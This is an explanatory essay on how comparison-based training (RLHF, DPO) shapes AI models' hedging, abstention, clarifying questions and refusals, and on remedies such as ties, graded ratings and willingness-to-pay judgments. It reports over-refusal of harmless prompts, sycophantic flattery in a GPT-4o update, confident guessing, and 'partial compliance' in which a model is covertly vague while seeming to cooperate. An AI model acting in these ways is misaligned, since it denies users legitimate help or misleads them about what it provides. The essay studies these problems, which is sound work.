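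Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model only on harmlessness choices, and it had a related weakness in that it couldn't distinguish more helpful answers to ordinary prompts from less helpful ones. Judges need to weigh the loss to the user against the risk to others, which requires some idea of how common dangerous requests are.

Some models have declined far too often. Nahar and colleagues took the rate for their frequent-abstention groups from a test in which Qwen2-VL completely refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. They also cite a factual test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the smallest share of false answers among the questions it attempted, but wrongly declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

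Over-refusal also limits what we can conclude from the Chatbot Arena votes. If most of the ethical refusals there were needless, they mostly deserved their low win rate. The votes would then mislead developers only about the minority of requests where answering could hurt someone.

### Partial answers

A model doesn't have to choose between answering in full and refusing outright. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five ways of responding to a request that might be harmful:

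- a direct refusal with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, in which the model declines but offers related information
- partial compliance, in which it gives general information without usable details and never says that it is refusing
- full compliance

In one study, 480 people imagined themselves in different situations and rated a chatbot's replies, giving 3,840 ratings of query-response pairs. Each question could have a harmless or a harmful motive. For example, participants imagined asking how organizations prevent network intrusions, either as a security specialist protecting an employer or as a hacker hoping to get past the defenses.

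Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their motive. Partial compliance came next, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal. Participants' motive had a negligible effect on the ratings, and how well the reply matched their expectations had the largest effect.

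The form of the chatbot's reply strongly affected whether participants thought it had handled the ethical side of the request appropriately, even after the researchers accounted for the participants' motives. Users' judgments of whether a refusal was right may therefore partly reflect how pleasant it was. Participants with a harmful motive also reacted worse to refusals than those with a harmless one, so the people whose requests most needed refusing would rate refusals lowest. But the participants were playing a role, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in it.

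Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, score the same five kinds of reply. They presented each question once alone, once with a harmless motive and once with a harmful one. They also used 440 questions from another collection, CASE-Bench, that sounded harmful but could be harmless in context.

Users liked partial compliance best of the four alternatives to full compliance, but the reward models often scored it lowest of those four. Several reward models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was harmful. On the harmful-sounding questions, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. The nine language models the researchers tested used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal.

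The reward models' disagreement with users doesn't by itself show the models were wrong. Even general information may be too much if the prompt says the user is a hacker, while a full answer is better if it says the user is protecting an employer. A partial answer makes most sense when the motive is unknown. The study did not measure how much harm each kind of reply would prevent, and the researchers had screened every reply to make sure it contained nothing harmful.

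In the address example, suppose the model gives a partial answer by suggesting that the user ask a mutual friend for the address. Each user then loses 0.5 units, instead of the 1 unit they lose with a refusal. If this prevents all 500 units of harm, the partial answer's average value is +4.5, compared with +4 for a refusal. If it prevents less than 90% of the harm, the refusal is better. Either way, users would vote 100 to 0 for the partial answer over the refusal, and 100 to 0 for the full address over the partial answer. Unless developers reward safe partial answers directly, training on such votes would still move the model toward giving out the address.

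Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, can also mislead users in a way their ratings may not reflect, because the model appears to cooperate while being deliberately vague. A user with a good reason for asking may not realize that anything is missing or that they should look elsewhere. Participants gave lower ratings to redirections, in which the model says openly that it is withholding the specifics. The two kinds of reply also differed in other ways, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap came from that openness.

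## Is comparison training what makes models drop these behaviors?

Comparison training probably makes some models less likely to express doubt. But it isn't the only possible cause, because developers also rely on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which favors guessing.

### From judges' choices to a model's behavior

To blame comparison training for the loss of a behavior, we have to show that judges disfavor the behavior, that reward models learn to score it lower, and that language models trained on those scores then display less of it.

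Testing the first claim requires votes on pairs of answers that differ only in the behavior. There are many votes on refusals, but the competing answers usually differ in other ways too. Testing the second claim requires a reward model's scores for matched pairs, which Fein and colleagues provided for hedged answers.

Reward models don't simply copy judges, however. Fein and colleagues also gave them short and long versions of correct answers to math questions, averaging 171 and 477 words. The older DeBERTa model favored the long versions. The developers of several newer reward models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and those models penalized the long versions, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer. The underlying language model may matter too. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B started from different language models and went through the same training,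 but they penalized hedges to different degrees.

The third claim has the weakest support. Testing it requires two copies of the same language model that differ only in whether they received comparison training. Researchers would also have to count the behavior separately where it helps and where it doesn't, because a model that drops only its needless hedges has improved.

A low score from a reward model may not change a language model much. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the change, and other rewards can outweigh the low score. Some behaviors may also have been rare before comparison training began.

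The before-and-after comparisons described earlier gave mixed results. Zhou and colleagues saw hedging decline, though imitation training may have contributed. Shaikh and colleagues saw little change in clarifying questions. Leng and colleagues reduced overconfidence by changing how training rewarded stated confidence, but that doesn't show how much of the overconfidence came from ordinary comparison training.

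### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning. The model's confidence here is the probability it gives each option, so if it is well calibrated, about 70% of the options it rates at 70% are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the results.

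This result doesn't show that comparison training is the cause, because rewarding correct answers can have the same effect. Suppose a calibrated model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%. If a judge who knows the right answer compares the two over many such questions, A wins 70% of the time, and scores fitted to those comparisons put A above B by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Training with β = 0.5 then raises the probability of A to 93%. If the reward is instead 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A averages 0.4 points more than B, and the same training raises its probability to 84%. Both methods make the model overconfident, since A is still right only 70% of the time.

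*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the training formulas. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each piece of text occurs in its data. DPO fits the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another, which pushes the model toward overconfidence in the preferred answers. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward rather than matching the data, so the paper predicts that it will cause overconfidence too. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another round of fine-tuning to correct the overconfidence.

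The GPT-4 results also use the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters A to D, which users normally don't see. A model could lose its calibration on these letters and still write "I'm not sure" at the right times, or stay calibrated and never express doubt in words. OpenAI's plots support the idea that later training can damage a model's internal signal of doubt, but they don't measure how often GPT-4 hedged or declined to answer.

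Comparison training can also make answers more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and DPO reduced some kinds of false answers, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Nor does comparison training always suppress doubt. InstructGPT hedged too much, which suggests that the effect depends on what the judges reward.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve comparisons. They study hallucinations, which they define as plausible false statements, and trace their origin to pretraining. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns in its data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays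 appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests don't reward it for doing so. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, since even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

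Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench for programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that an abstention may still score lower than a "fair" answer containing false statements. They add that tests that mark answers only right or wrong also give no credit for expressing doubt, leaving out dubious details or asking for clarification.

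Comparisons can penalize abstention less than these tests do. A judge who knows the truth would rank a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, so abstaining would win most comparisons against a guess with less than a 50% chance of being right. A test that gives 0 for both abstentions and wrong answers rewards guessing even when the guess has a 1% chance of being right. But a judge who can't check the answer may also prefer the guess every time, so a model that guesses wildly could have learned to do so from either comparisons or tests.

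A benchmark's scoring can affect a model even if developers don't train on the benchmark. If they choose between versions of the model by benchmark score, they will tend to keep the version that guesses more. The effect is more direct when they use the same scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under this scoring, but they don't train otherwise identical models with and without it. Like the case against comparison training, their explanation therefore lacks this kind of controlled evidence. It fits abstention best of the four behaviors and can extend to clarifying questions, but it doesn't explain why a model would stop refusing dangerous requests. It also doesn't explain why reward models score a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, since a test that scores this way gives both 0.

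### How large should the penalty for a wrong answer be?

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

To see why this works, let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

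p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

The table applies the formula to an answer with an 80% chance of being right, like the tenant's appeal deadline.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
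| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. The last row matches the values in the tenant's example. The first row is ordinary scoring, where a wrong answer loses no points.

Many earlier tests already penalized wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues also state the threshold in the question and put it into the tests that developers already compete on, rather than a separate hallucination test. If the threshold isn't stated, cautious models score best when the penalty is large and bold ones when it is small, so the ranking depends on a number that the models aren't given. If it is stated, the same model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

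Researchers could use this to check whether a model can detect its likely mistakes, by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing its accuracy and error rates. If the model abstained more as the threshold rose, and its remaining answers became correspondingly more accurate, it could detect its likely mistakes, and its usual guessing would come from incentives. If its answers became no more accurate, changing the scoring alone wouldn't be enough.

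The method still treats all mistakes on a question as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and its users.

### How often leading models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The hallucination rate it reports is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered only partially or didn't answer.

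In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort.

The rate is not the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often, but on a relatively small set of questions, because only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share correctly.

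Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. This is the same as setting t to 0.5. The following results for two leading models are rough estimates from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
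| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher when only correct answers count, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. Anyone who compared these models by accuracy alone would choose the one that guesses more, which is the pressure Kalai and colleagues describe. The penalty of 3 is only an illustration, because Artificial Analysis didn't use that rule and the models might have answered differently if it had.

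Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate shows that a leading model can abstain on most of the questions it can't answer. The two OpenAI models have similar rates to each other, as do the two Google models, so the developers' choices may explain much of the difference. But the test compares finished models, so it can't show which choices mattered. Google could have used different comparisons, penalized wrong answers during reinforcement learning or trained its models directly to abstain.

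### What developers train models on now

Comparisons are now only one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained ChatGPT's models at the time. It first trained them to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave.

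OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each signal had or which ones came from comparisons. A signal for helpfulness could come from a reward model trained on comparisons, from a grader with a list of criteria, or from both, so we can't tell from the document what share of the training relied on comparisons. The document also covers only one company's methods in 2025.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers who collect preference data still usually train on rankings instead of ratings. He adds that the balance between human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released both a complete human preference dataset and the methods used to collect it, so outside researchers can rarely repeat a developer's training with and without the comparisons.

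Developers can also build comparisons from checkable answers. In mathematics, they can make a pair automatically by labeling a correct answer "chosen" and an incorrect one "rejected". If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter G, they can choose a poem that follows the rule over one that doesn't. Neither method depends on which answer a judge prefers, so a judge's distaste for hedging can't affect the pairs. But if neither answer in a pair is an abstention, the pair can't directly teach the model when to abstain.

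Comparisons can encourage guessing even when abstentions never lose a vote. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong. Suppose a model gives the tenant two wrong deadlines, and the judge chooses the one closer to the truth. Training then makes that wrong answer more likely, although "I don't know" would have been better for the tenant.

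### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

When developers combine several rewards, whether training encourages a behavior depends partly on the rewards' weights. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on a reward for honesty and gains 2 points on a reward for users' approval. If honesty has 90% of the weight and approval 10%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.7. If the weights are 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2, so training encourages it.

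OpenAI believes something like this happened in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update, fully released on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It went too far to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The company believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also reports that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

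Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the model. The results suggested users liked the update, and OpenAI's automated tests of behavior also looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

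This episode is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead developers. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys a validating reply gives it a thumbs-up before finding out whether the advice was good.

OpenAI's sycophantic update is weaker evidence about comparison training. Users give a thumbs-up to a single reply without comparing it to another, and OpenAI combined the new reward with several other changes without showing how much each contributed to the sycophancy. The company also didn't report whether the updated model hedged, asked questions, abstained or refused less often. The same reward could overrate flattery and sometimes underrate these four behaviors, but an increase in flattery doesn't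 show that useful warnings or questions disappeared.

OpenAI responded by giving users' approval less influence over releases. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

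## Does recording how much better an answer is solve the problem?

A good warning can lose most comparisons even though it is better on average. Recording the size of each difference can correct for this, but only if judges know the sizes and have a scale wide enough to report them. Ties and graded ratings help in some cases. Having judges express the differences as sums of money could in principle recover the warning's average value.

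### Letting judges call a tie

The smallest change is to let judges call two answers equally good. In the warning example, a needless warning makes an answer only 1 unit worse, so judges might call those 90 comparisons ties. If each tie counts as half a win, 10 wins and 90 ties give the warning a win rate of 55% instead of 10%. Its score moves from 2.2 below the plain answer's to 0.2 above. A model that warned half the time before training would then warn 55% of the time with β = 1 and 60% with β = 0.5.

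This works only if judges overlook nearly all the small losses. The warning's wins must outnumber its losses, so judges would have to score more than 80 of the 90 needless warnings as ties.

How developers handle ties also matters. If they discard them, the warning wins all 10 remaining comparisons. The table compares three warnings, assuming judges call every needless warning a tie when they can.

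| Warning | Average value | Win rate, no ties allowed | Win rate, ties count as half | Win rate, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 50 units in 10 of 100 cases | +4.1 | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| Saves 5 units in 10 of 100 cases | −0.4 | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| Saves 50 units in 1 of 100 cases | −0.49 | 1% | 50.5% | 100% |

Allowing ties favors all three warnings, even though only the first is worth keeping. Recording small losses as ties counts them as zero, which is safe only when they add up to less than the gains.

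Clarifying questions have the same problem. In the football example, soccer fans lose 0.2 units to a short delay. If they call that a tie, the question's win rate rises from 40% to 70%, which is the right result. But if 90% of users meant soccer, the direct answer would be better on average than the question, and the question's win rate would still be 55%.

Allowing ties helps abstentions and refusals less. A tenant who wants a deadline is unlikely to rate "I don't know" as good as the correct date. Because a safety refusal mainly benefits someone else, even users who called every comparison a tie would give it a win rate of only 50%.

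Some developers rule ties out. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made judges choose between two answers unless neither was valid, so that judges would look closely at small differences. They then discarded the 22% of pairs on which the judges' combined preference was zero. *TODO* (2024) takes the opposite approach, with a variant of DPO that treats a tie as a third possible outcome.

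### Tie training

Ties can also stop a model from relying on features, such as length, that often accompany good answers without making them better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calls this tie training. Developers add pairs of equally good answers to the ordinary comparisons and choose the "winner" of each pair at random. They can instead enter each pair twice, with each answer winning once, which has the same effect as counting a tie as half a win for each.

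Suppose a model scores the longer of two equally good answers 2 points higher, which implies an 88% chance that the longer one wins. Each record where the longer answer wins pushes the gap up by 0.12, and each record where it loses pushes the gap down by 0.88. With equal numbers of each, the gap shrinks to zero.

The researchers tested this by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between hotels. Features such as price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Others, such as lobby size and the number of employees, did not matter but closely tracked quality in the training data. With ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time when that pattern held and 64% when it was reversed. Adding ties between hotels that differed strongly in the irrelevant features raised accuracy to 87% when the pattern was reversed and left it unchanged when the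 pattern held.

More ordinary comparisons would probably not have achieved this. In a separate test with a simple neural network, accuracy under a reversed pattern stayed near 25% as the researchers increased the data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so developers can get similar results from fewer ties by choosing the ones whose two answers the model scores most differently.

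In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) have the impression that some companies already collect ties but leave them out of training. They also point out that judges who must pick between nearly equal answers are especially likely to be swayed by irrelevant features. A judge forced to choose between two equally useful answers may reject the one that says "I'm not sure".

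Tie training could therefore reduce a reward model's bias against hedged wording, although none of these studies tested this. But hedging does affect an answer's value, so if developers labeled every hedged answer as equal to its plain version, the reward model would learn to ignore hedges even on wrong answers, where they help. The method also depends on judges recognizing which answers are equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, one of its authors agreed that tie training cannot go beyond the quality that careful judges can see.

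### Graded ratings

Judges can also say whether an answer is slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected such ratings from three to five judges for most pairs, and kept about 7,100 pairs. They compared three ways of training a reward model. The regular method ignores the strength of a preference. The margin method requires the preferred answer's score to lead by more when the preference is stronger. The scaled method weights each comparison 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, as if a strong preference had occurred several times.

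The difference between margins and weights matters for the warning. Suppose judges mark a needless warning as slightly worse (1) and a needed one as much better (3). With weights, the 10 wins count as 30 and the 90 losses still count as 90. The pushes on the score gap balance when

30 × (1 − P) = 90 × P

so P, the warning's predicted chance of winning, rises from 10% to 25%. The warning still loses, but by less.

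The warning does worse with margins than without them. Under the regular method, each win already pushed the gap up by 0.9, and no push can exceed 1, so requiring a larger lead adds almost nothing. Each of the 90 losses pushed the gap down by only 0.1, so margins can strengthen those pushes much more. The gap widens from −2.2 to −3.1, and the predicted chance of winning falls to about 4%.

The table compares the score gaps for two warnings that each help in 10 of 100 cases, assuming that judges mark both as much better when they help. The last two rows use the true number of units instead of the ratings.

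| What training does with the size of the difference | Gap when the warning saves 50 units | Gap when it saves 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Uses the rating as a margin | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Uses the rating as a weight | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Uses the true units as a weight | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Fits the gap to the true units | +4.1 | −0.4 |

Weights proportional to the true differences give the better answer the higher score, because training then compares total gains with total losses. A scale from 1 to 3 is too narrow for this. With that scale, the warning gets the higher score only if it helps in more than 25% of cases, compared with 50% when training ignores strength and about 43% with margins. But a warning that saves 50 units is worth giving if it helps in more than about 2% of cases.

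Rating each answer separately has the same limit. If judges rate answers from 1 to 5, the largest possible gain is four times the smallest recorded loss, while the warning applies only when the ratio is more than nine. Judges may also give two answers the same rating when the difference is small, which has the same effect as a tie. Wang and colleagues' judges still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating.

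In their experiments, the scaled method scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while the regular and margin methods both scored 91.5. Part of the benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer when a request is unsafe. The regular method scored 90.5 on that part, the scaled method 93.2 and the margin method 94.6. Strength ratings may therefore help with refusals, but this is an indirect test because the training data excluded unsafe content. RewardBench also counts correct choices regardless of how much each one matters.

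The benefits were smaller when the researchers used DPO to train language models. All three versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, and the differences were well within the margin of error.

### Inferring strength from indirect signals

Developers could infer the strength of a preference instead of asking judges to state it. *ResponseRank* tests two signals for this, how quickly a judge chose and how many judges agreed, and also tests stated strength. It sorts comparisons by one of these three signals and trains the reward model to reproduce the order, with larger score gaps for stronger preferences. Because judges work at different speeds, it ranks each judge's response times separately.

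In a test on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 judges and four judgments per pair, agreement between judges worked best. Using it raised the reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3 percentage points and matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. The preference strength that judges stated added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time did poorly, perhaps because judges also had to answer other questions about each pair.

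For the warning, these signals could point the wrong way. Judges can quickly agree that a warning is needless, but they need more time and knowledge to recognize that a confident answer about passports is wrong. They may therefore be slow and divided when the warning is most valuable.

Even a reliable signal would only rank comparisons by how much better the preferred answer is. If the needed warnings ranked above the needless ones, the reward model would learn that the gains were larger than the losses, but not whether they were 5 or 5,000 times as large. *ResponseRank* also discards ties, although it suggests using them as evidence of small differences.

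### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum ask judges how much better one answer is than another, instead of just which one is better. In their medical-error example, adding up these amounts favors the model that avoids the error, although that model loses on two of the three prompts.

The proof that no method can always find the best model from wins alone uses a simpler case. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B gives the better answer to a question about style. One developer values the medical improvement at 100 and the stylistic one at 1. Another values them at 1 and 100. The first should choose A and the second should choose B, but their comparison data are identical, since both record a win for A on the first prompt and a win for B on the second. Any fixed method must give both developers the same model, so one of them gets the wrong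 one. Repeating the comparisons doesn't help, because it produces the same two results each time.

The proof holds even if everyone agrees which answer is better and judges make no mistakes. It does require a trade-off, because a model that gave the better answer to both questions would satisfy both developers. Whitfill and Slocum found such trade-offs in practice. When they tracked 100 test comparisons during a DPO run, the model's fit improved overall but became worse than at the start on 27% of them.

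To measure the trade-offs, they asked judges for their willingness to pay, the most each judge would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. An improvement worth $5 should then count as much as five improvements worth $1 each.

They fit the reward model by minimizing

(score of answer B − score of answer A − stated value of moving from A to B)²

summed over all the comparisons. In the warning example, let d be the warning's score minus the plain answer's. The 90 needless warnings have a value of −1 and the 10 needed ones a value of +50, so training minimizes

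90 × (d + 1)² + 10 × (d − 50)²

The squared error is smallest at d = (500 − 90)/100 = 4.1, the warning's average value, because the average always minimizes squared error. If the warning saved only 5 units, the same calculation would give −0.4.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough accurate data, this version of RLHF selects the best model available. They also adapt DPO by fitting its implied score gap to the stated amount, and call the result cardinal DPO.

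### Results with willingness to pay

The researchers hired five judges, who gave more than 25,000 valuations of pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The judges reported that stating an amount made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer. The amounts seem to reflect obvious differences in importance. In one high-value pair, the worse answer was only an error message. In a low-value pair, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

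On comparisons held out of training, cardinal DPO predicted the stated amounts with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. This supports the view that the amounts contain information that the choices lack.

In the first experiment, judges considered two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better answer to each prompt, stated what the improvement was worth and said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which cardinal DPO was right in 91.7% and ordinary DPO in 33.3%.

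This is the most direct evidence that the amounts help developers choose between models. It also shows that counting wins usually gave the right result on these prompts. The same people supplied the amounts and the overall preferences, so the experiment tests whether judges are consistent with themselves, not whether they correctly foresee an answer's consequences.

The second experiment used simulated judgments. A reward model supplied the "true" value of every answer, so the differences were known exactly. Ordinary DPO used only which answer had the higher value, while cardinal DPO also used the size of the difference. The gain in average reward over the starting model, a version of Mistral-7B, was 50% larger with cardinal DPO than with ordinary DPO. Cardinal DPO did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large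 differences in value, as the theory predicts.

The third experiment trained the same language model on the real amounts. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favored the answer that the human judge preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important each difference was and decided whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
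| All comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO was about as accurate as ordinary DPO overall, but more accurate on the comparisons that mattered more. Ordinary DPO did better on style, which Whitfill and Slocum regard as effort wasted on small improvements, and the pattern fits their theory.

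The gains on real data are modest, however. Both models were close to chance on the full set of comparisons and lost more than 94% of the time to GPT-4. The results depended heavily on β. In a further test, overall accuracy was 65% for cardinal DPO and 50% for ordinary DPO at β = 0.01, but 34% for both at β = 0.25. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the methods scored 33.7% and 33.3%.

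Whitfill and Slocum did not measure whether their models hedged, asked clarifying questions, abstained or refused more appropriately. Giving less weight to style might reduce the penalty for a hedge whose wording the judge dislikes, but their results don't show whether it did.

### Predicting a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep ordinary comparisons but change what the reward model predicts. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts the average and spread of a bell curve, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. During training, the predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a value drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. Training adjusts the distributions to make the recorded choices likely.

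A wide range suggests that something hidden affects the answer's value. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in value the visible text could explain. When they trained the bell-curve version on only the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, the share was 89%, and with only the harmlessness ones it was 77%. It fell to 53% when they combined the two without recording which standard the judge had used. Developers could use this figure to find datasets that mix conflicting standards.

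They can also make a model more cautious by scoring each answer at the low end of its range. The researchers used the first percentile, the value that an answer falls below only 1% of the time. One test prompt asked for an article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher average value than the refusal, but it also had a wider range because it was helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Its low end was therefore worse, so the refusal scored higher.

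The table shows the reward models' results on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to jailbreaks, and on ordinary prompts where judges had chosen the more helpful answer. All the models were trained on the combined data.

| Reward model | Preferred the unsafe answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, scored by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
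| Bell curve, scored by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of values, scored by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of values, scored by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version cut the rate at which the reward model preferred unsafe answers from 25.1% to 13.4% and lost only 2 points of accuracy on ordinary prompts. The improvement came from scoring each answer by the low end of its range of possible scores, since both versions did worse than the standard method when they used the average. The researchers tested reward models and did not train language models on the low-end scores.

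Scoring by the low end favors caution whether or not caution is worthwhile. Suppose the reward model somehow learned the true values in the warning example. The plain answer is worth 0 in 90 cases and −50 in 10, and the answer with a warning is worth −1 in 90 cases and 0 in 10. At the first percentile, the plain answer scores −50 and the answer with a warning scores −1, so the warning wins. If the plain answer's worst value were only −5, the warning would still win, with −1 against −5, although it would make readers worse off on average.

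The rule can also miss a disaster that is rare enough. If the plain answer lost 5,000 units in 1 case out of 200, its first percentile would still be 0, so the rule would still rank it above the warning, even though its average value would be −25, compared with about −1 for the warning.

In practice, the reward model doesn't learn the true values. When the only evidence is that the warning wins 10% of its comparisons with the plain answer, two narrow ranges of values with close averages fit as well as two wide ranges with distant averages. Comparisons with other answers can narrow the possibilities, but the researchers proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by average value from comparisons alone. Distributional preference learning can detect that judges disagree about an answer and still not measure how much is at stake for each of them.

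### Can judges report sizes reliably?

That theorem doesn't apply when judges state how much better one answer is than another, so the weaknesses of this method lie in what judges know and report. Random errors are the easiest to deal with because they partly cancel when developers average many reports. Whitfill and Slocum found that their judges agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared comparisons. Wang and colleagues' graded ratings had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

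Wang and colleagues raised this score to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar ratings for each pair and discarding pairs on which the judges still disagreed or had no clear preference. This method removes careless ratings but could also remove an expert's. Suppose four judges find a warning slightly annoying, but a fifth knows that the answer is dangerously wrong. The method discards the fifth judge's rating, which is the only one that reflects the warning's value.

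Measuring rare benefits also requires a lot of data. In a sample of 10 cases from the warning example, there is a 35% chance that none is important. The sample average would then be −1, even if every judge reported the exact value.

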